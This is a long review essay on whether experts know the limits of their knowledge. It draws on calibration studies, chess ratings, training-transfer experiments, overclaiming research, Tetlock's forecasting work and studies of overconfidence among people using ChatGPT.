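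On questions that asked for a quantity, such as a number of students, experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was because the IT figures were so large, averaging 27 billion. Students may have found it hard to make their ranges wide enough for numbers that large.

Another 136 students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected experts' ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48% of the time. They were nearly right about the novices but far off about the experts. They correctly predicted, however, that experts would give narrower ranges and come closer to the truth.

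The experts in this study knew their subject but had no practice at the task. A student may know many people at her university without ever having estimated what share of them come from San Diego and then checked the answer. This is one reason to be careful about applying the result to professionals doing their usual work, but McKenzie and colleagues list earlier studies in which professionals did little better. Specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges in their own fields that contained the true figure only 40–60% of the time. Currency experts predicted exchange rates a day or a week ahead more accurately than well-informed novices, but both groups' 90% ranges were right between 40% and 56% of the time. The exception was a group of auditors, whose 98% ranges for account balances were right 93% of the time. The experimenters had also given them detailed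 training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, so their auditing experience may not explain the result.

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, used confidence ratings to compare experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment with nonexperts in each field. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers.

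Experts can be less overconfident than novices overall but more confident in their mistakes, as an invented example shows. A novice gets 10 of 20 questions right, and is 75% sure of her right answers and 65% sure of her wrong ones. Her average confidence is 70%, so she is overconfident by 20 points. An expert gets 16 right, and is 90% sure of those and 70% sure of the four he got wrong. His average confidence is 86% and his accuracy is 80%, so he is overconfident by only six points. *The Overconfidence Game*, an account by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, also attributes the experts' advantage to their getting more answers right.

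The experts' smaller gap is weak evidence that they knew their limits, because the questions were easier for them and people tend to be less overconfident on easier questions (the hard-easy effect).

Han and Dunning conclude that expertise keeps experts from seeing what they don't know, but this may be too harsh. Experts and novices get different questions wrong. Because experts get the ordinary questions right, more of the ones they miss will be questions that mislead people who reason well, and high confidence is natural on those. Checking this would require comparing the confidence of experts and novices on questions that both got wrong. Even if this explanation is right, wrong advice from a confident expert does the client just as much harm.

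### Chess players and their ratings

If overconfidence came only from missing feedback, tournament chess players should judge their own skill almost perfectly. Each has a public rating, usually Elo, that rises after wins, falls after losses and predicts results well. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated players aged 5 to 88 from 22 countries, with an average of nearly 19 years of tournament play.

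They asked players for their current rating and then for the rating that would reflect their true ability. Players generally knew the first number. The second was, on average, 89 points higher than their actual rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) ≈ 0.63

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. So the average player expected to beat somebody with the same rating by about 6¼ to 3¾ over ten games, where the ratings predict a tie. Young (2025) reports that 29% thought their rating was right and 14% thought it was too high, which leaves more than half who thought it was too low.

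The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since a player whose rating is low because of a bad run is right to think she is better than it. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

That figure makes the players look slightly worse than they are, because ratings move slowly. For most adult players, the international federation's formula adds 20 times the difference between the actual and the expected score, so someone who was 89 points underrated would gain about 2.5 points on average in her first game against an equally rated opponent. After 30 games she would have closed a little over half of the gap. But if the players had been right, their ratings should have been rising towards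 the numbers they gave, and according to Young the follow-up found no evidence that they had been underrated.

These results fit poorly with the Bayesian account, in which people overestimate themselves because they have too little evidence to override an optimistic starting point. After 19 years and with a rating posted on a wall, the starting point should hardly matter. Dunning counts the results in favour of the dual-burden account, but they don't clearly support it either. A weak player needs no skill at chess to read her rating, though she may need it to see why she lost. If she thinks she threw away a winning position through one careless slip, she can go on believing that the rating understates her.

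Optimism would be a simpler explanation for the result, and Heck and colleagues lean toward it. The question may have encouraged optimistic answers, since "true ability" could mean how well someone plays on a good day. But players also predicted too many points for themselves in imaginary ten-game matches, where bad days count as well as good ones.

Predictions about real tournaments showed the same pattern. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, found that chess players overestimated how they would finish, though their guesses were somewhat related to their results. Poker players' guesses were random, with an upward bias. Luck decides much of a single poker tournament, so even a player who knew her own skill exactly could not have predicted her finish well. The randomness is therefore little evidence of poor self-knowledge, but luck doesn't explain the upward bias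 as easily. *Unskilled and optimistic* notes that the weaker chess players in that study were again the more overconfident.

The chess result is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who asked when experts' intuitions about their work are reliable. A strong player can be excellent at sensing bad moves and still overestimate her own strength. The weather forecaster differs from her in a way that may matter, because he has to state a probability every day and is wrong in public if it is badly off. A chess player gets exact feedback on her games but none on her private estimate of her strength, and she can choose every move without using that estimate.

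The top-rated players may have become realistic about their strength as they improved, which would suggest that expertise cures overconfidence. But players who are realistic about their weaknesses may be the ones who improve, or the best players may have less room to overstate their strength. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same players to estimate their true strength repeatedly as their ratings rose.

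## Does good calibration carry over from one subject to another?

A weather forecaster who is right 70% of the time when she says 70% might do just as well with elections or medical diagnoses, because years of checked forecasts have taught her how often she is wrong. She might also have learned only how often she is wrong about the weather. Comparing her with other forecasters can't show which is true, so researchers would have to test her on the other subjects.

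### Psychologists in and out of psychology

Experts know more of the answers in their own field, and that alone makes them look less overconfident there. Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether experts also have a better sense of the limits of their knowledge in that field, because they have thought about the whole subject. They gave graduate students in psychology 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set, so the hard-easy effect could not bias the comparison, and their calibration was no different between the two.

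These students judged themselves as accurately outside their subject as inside it. Matching the questions for difficulty made the comparison fair but unlike real life, where experts usually find questions outside their field harder.

The same team compared graduate students with its usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on two sets of 73 questions chosen so that both groups got the same share right. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated when they said they were 50% or 100% sure. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed this to intelligence, because graduate schools select for it, but extra years of study could also explain it. The difference was small compared with the effect of question difficulty.

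People are badly calibrated on subjects they know nothing about. People who tried to tell whether a European or an Asian child had made a drawing were right 53% of the time, and people who tried to predict from a chart whether a share would rise or fall were right 47% of the time. Their confidence bore no relation to their accuracy. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they were 65% to 70% confident.

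In another task, people judged whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. Those who first studied ten labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who studied ten unlabelled ones, who got 51% right. The labelled samples may have improved people's self-knowledge as well as their skill, but the improvement in skill alone could also explain the better calibration. Someone whose confidence stays around 70% whatever the task will look badly overconfident when she gets 51% right and almost perfectly calibrated when she gets 71% right.

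People's confidence changes with difficulty, but less than their accuracy does. Across 16 experiments by the Oregon team, average confidence was strongly correlated with average accuracy (0.91), but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students were not experts on foreign affairs and had no practice with probabilities, yet their calibration was close to perfect over most of the probability scale. The result rests on 1,921 judgements but only 15 events, so two or three unexpected outcomes could have made the same students look poorly calibrated.

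### Experts on probability, tested on geography

When an expert moves to a harder subject, her confidence should fall as far as her accuracy does. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured how far it fell in eight people who worked on probability judgement, including themselves and two of their assistants. All eight had read the research on overconfidence. For comparison, the researchers also tested 15 people whom they had trained months earlier with feedback on their calibration, and 12 untrained people who had answered a job listing.

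Everyone answered 500 questions with two options, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, or whether Rome or Tokyo is farther from Melbourne. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff decided in advance which questions were easy, by how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were. This avoided the mistake of using people's answers both to define difficulty and to measure overconfidence. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The researchers then calculated

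sensitivity = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

for each person. A score of 1 means that confidence changes exactly as much as accuracy, and 0 means that it doesn't change at all. The physicist imagined earlier, whose accuracy fell by 30 points between physics and history while her confidence fell by 15, would score 0.5.

| | Untrained | Trained | Probability researchers |
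|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence, in points | +6 | −3 | −7 |
| Typical gap between stated probability and share right, in points | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The typical gap in the table is the square root of the calibration error in Murphy's formula. By that measure, the researchers were no better calibrated than the people from the job centre. All eight were underconfident, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence. In an earlier study, 19 staff at the Oregon Research Institute, who were similar to the researchers but knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident.

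The researchers' knowledge did help in two ways. They said "100%" for only 8% of their answers and were right on 97% of those, whereas the untrained people said it for 22% of theirs and were right on 85%. The researchers also clearly adjusted their confidence to difficulty more than the other groups did, although they lowered it by only about 60% of what was needed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight researchers and two of them had designed the test. The researchers and the trained group were also told to be as well calibrated as possible, while the untrained group was not.

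The trained group's win may also have depended on the difficulty of the test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated how hard a test would have to be for each group to come out neither over- nor underconfident. The untrained group would need a test on which it got about 78% right, the trained group 63%, and the researchers 58%. The trained group happened to get 67%, close to its ideal, so an easier or harder test could have produced a different winner. Calling somebody "well calibrated" may therefore not mean much without saying how hard the questions were. A person can be well calibrated in her own field largely because the difficulty of its questions matches her usual confidence, and that match will break down in other fields.

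*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) asks whether an AI model overestimates itself more in the programming languages it handles badly. The researchers gave six language models, including GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The models also compared questions in pairs and picked the one they were more confident about, which gave a second set of scores. The paper concludes that overconfidence was greatest in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog and among the weakest models. Yet it also reports that overestimation rose with performance, with a correlation of 0.78. In that analysis, "overestimation" means the first confidence score minus the second, and neither is the share of correct answers. The paper also prints identical correlations and significance levels for the 37 languages and the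 six models, though a sample of six could not produce a result that significant. The graphs may well show a real gap in the rare languages, but the models found those questions harder, so the hard-easy effect would predict the gap anyway. The researchers leave open whether the pattern is purely statistical.

### Does training in one subject spread to others?

If calibration is a habit, teaching it with one kind of question should improve people's judgement on other kinds. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. People improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same result.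 About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

People improved too quickly to have gained a subtle new sense of their own ignorance, but they could learn from one feedback sheet that they say "100%" too often. That correction carries over easily to a task of similar kind and difficulty. On a much easier task it could make their calibration worse, as it seems to have done for the probability researchers.

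The trained people in the geography test came from these two experiments and had finished their training three months to a year earlier. So the benefit seems to have lasted, at least on general-knowledge questions like those in the training.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training in general knowledge carries over to petroleum engineering. Oil companies need engineers to give realistic ranges for quantities they can't measure, and one training course for all specialities would be cheaper than one for each. In the study, 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school in Adelaide answered each question with a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. After 30 general-knowledge questions, 25 of them received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and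 advised them to widen their ranges. Everyone then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

On general knowledge questions, feedback raised the share of the trained group's ranges that contained the right answer from 42% to 59%, still well short of 80%. On the petroleum questions, the trained group's share was 50%, practically the same as that of the group that had received no feedback.

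Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% is still better than the 42% the trained group started with, so perhaps half of the improvement carried over. Comparing the trained group with the untrained group is a safer guide, because the trained group started slightly behind, and a group that is behind partly through bad luck tends to catch up without help. But 72% of the untrained group had previously taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, which makes any benefit of the training harder to see. The researchers had also moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a small transfer, but not a large one.

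Their explanation is that people failed to recognise the petroleum questions as the same problem, although the format was identical. This is plausible, since a student who has just learned that she knows less than she thought about the Nile may see no reason to doubt what she knows about sandstone, which she has spent years studying. By the same reasoning, an expert who learned that she was overconfident in another subject would remain just as confident in her own.

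The study also tested these students inside and outside their field. Those who received no feedback did about equally badly on petroleum and on general knowledge, just as the psychology students had done equally well on their two sets of questions.

Two older studies that Babadimas and colleagues review are somewhat more encouraging. Adams and Adams found in 1961 that training on a series of different tasks improved calibration on a new one, though less than on the training tasks. Variety may have helped people see what the tasks had in common. Bornstein and Zickafoose reported in 1999 that practice with general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memory of an event they had witnessed. But people became less confident in accurate and inaccurate memories alike, so their confidence was no better a guide to which memories were accurate. A later study with business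 students, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found modest gains on football forecasts from less than half an hour of general training.

In the most carefully controlled training study, *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman et al., 2019), 61 people spent eight sessions judging which of two images had brighter lines and rating their confidence from 1 to 4. One group earned points for judging brightness well. The other earned points when its confidence matched its accuracy, scored as one minus the Brier score, with the four ratings treated as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The computer adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75% correct. Before and after training, both groups also took a memory test in which they chose which of two images they had seen before.

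The group that received feedback on its confidence improved its score about as much on the memory test, which was not part of the training, as on the task it trained on. This is the clearest transfer in any of these studies. But a person can gain many points under this rule without learning anything about herself. If she is right 75% of the time, she averages 0.64 points by always giving a rating of 2 and 0.81 by always giving a 3. She would gain just as much on any other task where she is right 75% of the time. Carpenter and colleagues also adjusted the memory test to keep people near that level when the images were shapes, though not when they were words.

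People's average confidence jumped in the first training session and then stayed level, much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had done nearly all their learning at once. Over the eight sessions, people also gradually got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in the brightness task. Carpenter and colleagues simulated a simple rise in confidence and showed that it couldn't explain this improvement. They also looked for the improvement in the memory task, but the evidence was too weak to say whether it had carried over. People already scored high on this skill there, so they may have had little room to improve.

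### One skill or several?

Other researchers have asked whether people who judge their own performance well on one task also do so on another. They mostly compare people's metacognitive efficiency, which is how well someone judges their own performance after adjusting for their skill at the task.

Results have been inconsistent. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, start from two earlier studies. One found that metacognitive efficiency in visual perception correlated with efficiency in memory, and the other found no such link. The first used two-option questions for both tasks, while the second mixed question formats. Lee and colleagues conclude that the link depends on the type of task. This makes it harder to call the skill general, since part of what people carry from one task to the next may be familiarity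 with a format.

*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* used four tasks, two on memory, one on visual perception and one on executive function (the ability to plan and control one's own actions). Metacognitive efficiency was positively correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks. In some of those pairs, people's performance was not correlated, so the link probably doesn't come from some people being better at everything. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* also found significant correlations between a knowledge task and a perception task, though people were on average more efficient in the knowledge task.

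By contrast, *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people's efficiency differed between memory and perception, and interprets this as a sign of limits specific to each. Its index of the difference is zero only if a person's two scores are identical. Measurement error alone can make it positive, so a positive result is weak evidence of such limits.

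Measurement error also weakens correlations, which may explain some of the studies that found none. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Unreliable tests are a serious problem when comparing people's calibration in two subjects. If each test has a reliability of 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.3, which a small study can easily miss. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. On a test of 100 questions, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

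Even a strong correlation between people's calibration in two subjects would not show that expertise in one protects against overconfidence in the other. It would mean that people who judge their own performance more accurately than others do in one subject tend to do so in the second as well. They could all judge themselves much less accurately in the second subject without changing the correlation. A stable trait that people had before they trained for anything would also produce it.

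A person's general level of confidence may well carry over from one subject to another. Bornstein and Zickafoose found it to be stable between general knowledge and eyewitness memory, which fits the evidence for a "core overconfidence" that differs from person to person. Such a trait could be harmless in a person's own field. A surgeon who is about 85% sure of most things will be well calibrated in surgery if she is right 85% of the time. If she is as sure about monetary policy but right 55% of the time, she will be overconfident there by 30 percentage points.

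### How directly have researchers tested the question?

Only two of these studies, the one with psychology students and the one with petroleum students, used the same method to test the same people inside and outside their own subject. Neither found that people judged themselves noticeably more or less accurately in their own subject. Both are weak tests of experts, because nearly all the participants were students and neither study gave the same outside questions to people from other fields. The geography test did include non-experts, but its eight experts specialised in the errors it was designed to catch. None of the three tested experienced professionals such as engineers or doctors on questions far from their work, so there is very little evidence that expertise either protects or harms people there.

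## Do experts claim knowledge they do not have?

One way to find out whether people know their limits is to ask how sure they are of their answers. Another is to ask what they understand or recognise and look for claims that can't be true. Psychologists have mostly done the second by having people write out how something works or by asking them about things that don't exist.

### Explaining how a zipper works

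In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

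People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found this illusion of understanding again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Someone who zips up a coat every morning may make the same mistake when she rates her understanding of zippers. Facts are different, because someone asked for the capital of Australia finds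 out at once whether she can name it.

The method compares people's self-ratings before and after they try to explain something, but people often rate themselves lower the second time even if they have done nothing in between. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) therefore included groups that explained nothing in two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Explaining still lowered people's ratings, but it also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms.

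People lowered their ratings of how well they understood snow after writing about zippers. Writing about zippers can't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of snow, so they seem to have lost some confidence in their knowledge generally. This is one of the few signs that discovering one's ignorance of one subject can lower confidence in another, but it doesn't show that people judged themselves more accurately afterwards. A meteorologist who lowers her rating for snow because she couldn't explain a zipper has become less accurate about herself.

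### Education and the curse of expertise

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that more educated participants accurately assessed their understanding of familiar topics they had not formally studied. But on topics related to their own degree subject, the more educated also overestimated their understanding.

Fisher and Keil attribute this to people with degrees not realising how much detail they had forgotten. Someone who studied chemistry ten years ago may remember that she could once explain how a catalyst works and assume she still can. She has no memory of ever being able to explain a zipper, so she does not make the same mistake there.

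This counts against the view that people judge their own knowledge well inside their field and badly outside it. But a degree subject is a poor proxy for expertise. If forgetting causes the illusion, the illusion should be weaker for knowledge a person uses at work every week than for parts of her field she last studied for an exam. Familiar topics are also a poor proxy for other people's specialities. A physicist who correctly judges that she half understands a refrigerator may still misjudge how well she understands price inflation.

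People can also overestimate their understanding more in subjects they know better. Suppose the chemist rates her understanding of catalysts at 6 when it deserves a 4, and accurately rates her understanding of zippers at 3. She overestimates only her understanding of catalysts, but she is still a better source on catalysts than on zippers.

### Recognising things that don't exist

Overclaiming is claiming to know things that one does not know or that do not exist. As an example, Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, asks readers in Wisconsin, a dairy state, what they know about Barjolet cheese, which doesn't exist. Invented items are a clean test of overclaiming because no real knowledge could justify recognising them.

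Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The tendency was specific to each field, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology, for example, tended to overclaim in biology. The researchers also gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. According to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), boosting people's sense of expertise in this way led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. An easy quiz teaches hardly any geography, so feeling like an expert seems to be enough to make people overclaim.

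People with real expertise seem less likely to overclaim, that is, to claim knowledge they do not have. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) pooled 17 of the researchers' own studies and found that people who really knew more about a topic overclaimed less, while people who felt they knew more overclaimed more. A notice from the journal that published the article describes the protection as modest (OBHDP, 2024). The Psychologist went too far when it took research on people who felt like experts to mean that experts are especially prone to overclaiming.

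A modest protection may not help much in practice, because people who know more usually also feel they know more. Imagine that each step up in real knowledge lowers overclaiming by 0.1 among people who feel equally expert, and each step up in felt expertise raises it by 0.3 among people who know equally much. If felt expertise rises by 0.4 of a step for each step of real knowledge, the total effect of knowing more is

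−0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.02

so the better-informed person overclaims about as much as anyone else. With a slightly weaker link between knowing and feeling, she would overclaim a little less. I made these numbers up, but they show why a real benefit of knowledge can be hard to see in actual experts.

The 2024 result also seems to clash with Han and Dunning's finding that experts were at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong answers, but the two tasks are different. An expert who meets an invented term can notice that she has never come across it, whereas a wrong answer to a real question may fit everything she knows. Experts may be good at recognizing unfamiliar terms but no better than anyone else at noticing that they believe something false.

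### What an introductory course does

To study the effects of learning the basics of a subject, Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, had students rate how familiar they were with real and invented terms before and after a semester-long class. According to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), a press release from the publisher, students who had taken introductory finance claimed 56% more knowledge of invented finance terms than at the start, compared with 8% more for students in a class on another topic. These percentages don't show how much knowledge the students claimed in total, and a 56% increase from a low starting level could still be small. A class in psychology and law had a similar effect, and its students were still overclaiming more two years later than before the class.

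Students who choose finance classes may differ from others in how readily their confidence grows, so Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on a different topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed to know more invented GPS terms than the others did. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test scores on that material.

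Atir and Dunning give two reasons. Students begin to see themselves as knowledgeable, and they learn enough about the subject to imagine what an unfamiliar term might mean. Someone who has just learned what bonds and dividends are can easily think up a meaning for "inverse dividend bond".

The finance students' claims to recognize invented terms are somewhat understandable, because nearly every odd-sounding term in a finance textbook is real, so a vague feeling of having seen one before is usually right. But the students also expressed more confidence that they could answer questions about the invented terms when the researchers gave them an incentive, which is harder to attribute to politeness or a loose use of the word "familiar".

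The results fit the beginner's bubble that Sanchez and Dunning found in their zombie-disease experiments, and suggest that a learner's overconfidence can spread to parts of the subject they have never seen.

### Solving logic problems with ChatGPT

People may also feel knowledgeable because they can easily look things up, which Meyers and colleagues mention as one possible cause of the illusion of explanatory depth. Having an AI system open is an extreme case of this easy access. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people the 20 logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had used, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in a window beside them. Participants had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

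Everyone in the first experiment used AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared the results with those of Jansen's participants. The second experiment included a group working without AI and offered all participants a small payment for accurate estimates.

| Group | People | Average score (of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
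| Jansen and colleagues, no AI | 3,543 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, no AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT clearly raised people's scores. Whether it also made them more overconfident depends on the comparison. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by more than twice as much as Jansen's participants did, but by the same amount as the people in the second experiment who worked alone. The second comparison is better, because Fernandes and colleagues recruited both groups at the same time and gave them the same incentive. ChatGPT also made people no better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer by the same person are picked at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where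 chance would give 50%.

In the first experiment, participants using ChatGPT guessed on average that they had scored 16.5, but none scored above 16. They seem to have misjudged mainly ChatGPT, which averaged 13.65 correct answers on its own when they thought it would get 17.7. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers. Someone who copies from a source she thinks gets nearly 18 right will reasonably expect a score near 18. If ChatGPT had got 18 right, many of these people would have looked well calibrated without knowing anything more about themselves.

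Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used AI, which is true of their statistical model but not of the raw figures. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated their results by 4.5 questions and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. In the second experiment, the difference between the bottom and top groups, measured in standard deviations, was about half as large with ChatGPT as without it.

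The model describes a person's guess like this:

share she thinks she got right = Φ((skill + *b*) / σ)

Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a proportion, *b* is the group's general optimism, and σ measures how loosely guesses follow skill. If σ is above 1, guesses bunch together, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones do. Fernandes and colleagues counted the Dunning-Kruger pattern as present only when *b* was above 0 and σ was above 1. When the model was fitted to the first experiment and Jansen's data, σ was 1.78 and *b* was 0.23 without AI, and σ was 1.01 and *b* was 0.45 with it.

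With the no-AI values, the model predicts that a person whose skill should get them 6 of the 20 questions right will guess a score of about 8.7, nearly three too high, while a person whose skill should get them 14 right will guess about 13.3, slightly too low. With the AI values, it predicts guesses of about 9.4 and 16.7, both roughly three too high. ChatGPT users were about equally overconfident whatever their skill. Luck can explain at least part of the difference that remains in the raw figures, because people who mostly copy the same source differ little in skill.

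The model uses one σ for everyone in a group, so it can't test the dual-burden account. The gap between weak and strong users narrowed because the strong ones became overconfident too, so the result gives little reason to hope that AI will correct the misjudgement.

Koch (2026) draws a similar lesson from a review of the research in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, arguing that AI improves people's work faster than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the work. Koch also says the gap between self-assessment and results widens with AI, but the second experiment doesn't support that. People don't always overestimate themselves, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people worked with or without an AI assistant and then predicted their scores on a six-question test. All five groups guessed too low on average, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question, and the differences between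 the groups were small enough to be chance.

In both of Fernandes's experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20, but did not score any better. The link is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Two other parts of the same questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it, were linked to overestimation more weakly or not at all. As with the finance terms, the result concerns how expert people feel, because Fernandes and colleagues did not test what they knew about AI. People who rate themselves generously on everything would produce the same correlation, even if their beliefs about AI had no effect.

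### Entering a new field

People who felt expert in biology tended to overclaim knowledge of biology, so a biologist who has never thought about economics may say that she doesn't know. She should be more likely to overclaim once she has read a book or two, because she then has the vocabulary and a framework that makes unfamiliar ideas sound familiar. She may feel that she understands the field without knowing what she has missed. The introductory students were in the same position, even without the confidence of a successful career elsewhere.

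People also overclaim knowledge of some subjects because they feel they ought to understand them. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because understanding inflation seems more respectable. An expert who addresses a public question could feel this pressure more strongly, since other people expect clever answers from her.

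Writing out an explanation is an easy precaution against overclaiming. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had tried and failed to explain how trade with China affects the American economy moved further towards economists' opinions than towards the public's. So did people who had failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. Atir and Dunning likewise recommend that teachers have students explain things to one another, give low-stakes quizzes, and discuss what a course leaves out.

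None of these experiments examined what people with measured expertise in one field claimed to know in another. Fisher and Keil compared degree subjects with familiar topics, and the overclaiming studies compared people with different levels of actual or perceived knowledge of one subject. A direct test would give the same list of real and invented economics terms to biologists and to people with no scientific training who know equally little economics. Repeating the test after both groups had taken the same introductory economics course would show whether a little learning misleads experts from another field more than it misleads beginners.

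## Are experts better forecasters than well-informed outsiders?

Forecasting researchers have tested experienced professionals both inside and outside their own speciality, which the calibration studies mostly didn't do. Forecasts suit this purpose because researchers can eventually check them against what happened, and any probability a forecaster gives shows how sure she was.

### Tetlock's experts and dilettantes

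The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 forecasts, inside and outside the experts' own areas, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election.

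Most of the experts did little better than someone who gives every outcome the same chance. They were also too sure of themselves. Outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not happen. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called political experts "pretty seriously overconfident".

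In Tetlock's study, people forecasting outside their own area, whom he called "dilettantes", did about as well as the specialists. Gavin Leech, who reviewed the research with Misha Yagudin in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), found on rereading Tetlock's book that the main comparison was between people with doctorates in an area and people with doctorates in something else. Many readers, Leech included, had thought that bright amateurs matched the experts. Tetlock did not define "dilettante" until the last appendix. The undergraduates in the study did far worse than either group.

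Tetlock found that specialist knowledge adds little to forecasting accuracy once somebody is educated and follows the news. A scholar of Chinese politics who forecasts a Canadian election knows how elections usually go and can read the Canadian polls. A surgeon with views on monetary policy is much further from her own field, and the study doesn't show how well she would forecast.

Tetlock found that accuracy was related to how people thought. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, foxes forecast better than hedgehogs over both short and long periods, whether they were experts or dilettantes. Hedgehogs erred mostly by predicting too much change. They did notably badly on long-term forecasts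 in their own speciality, possibly because hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more.

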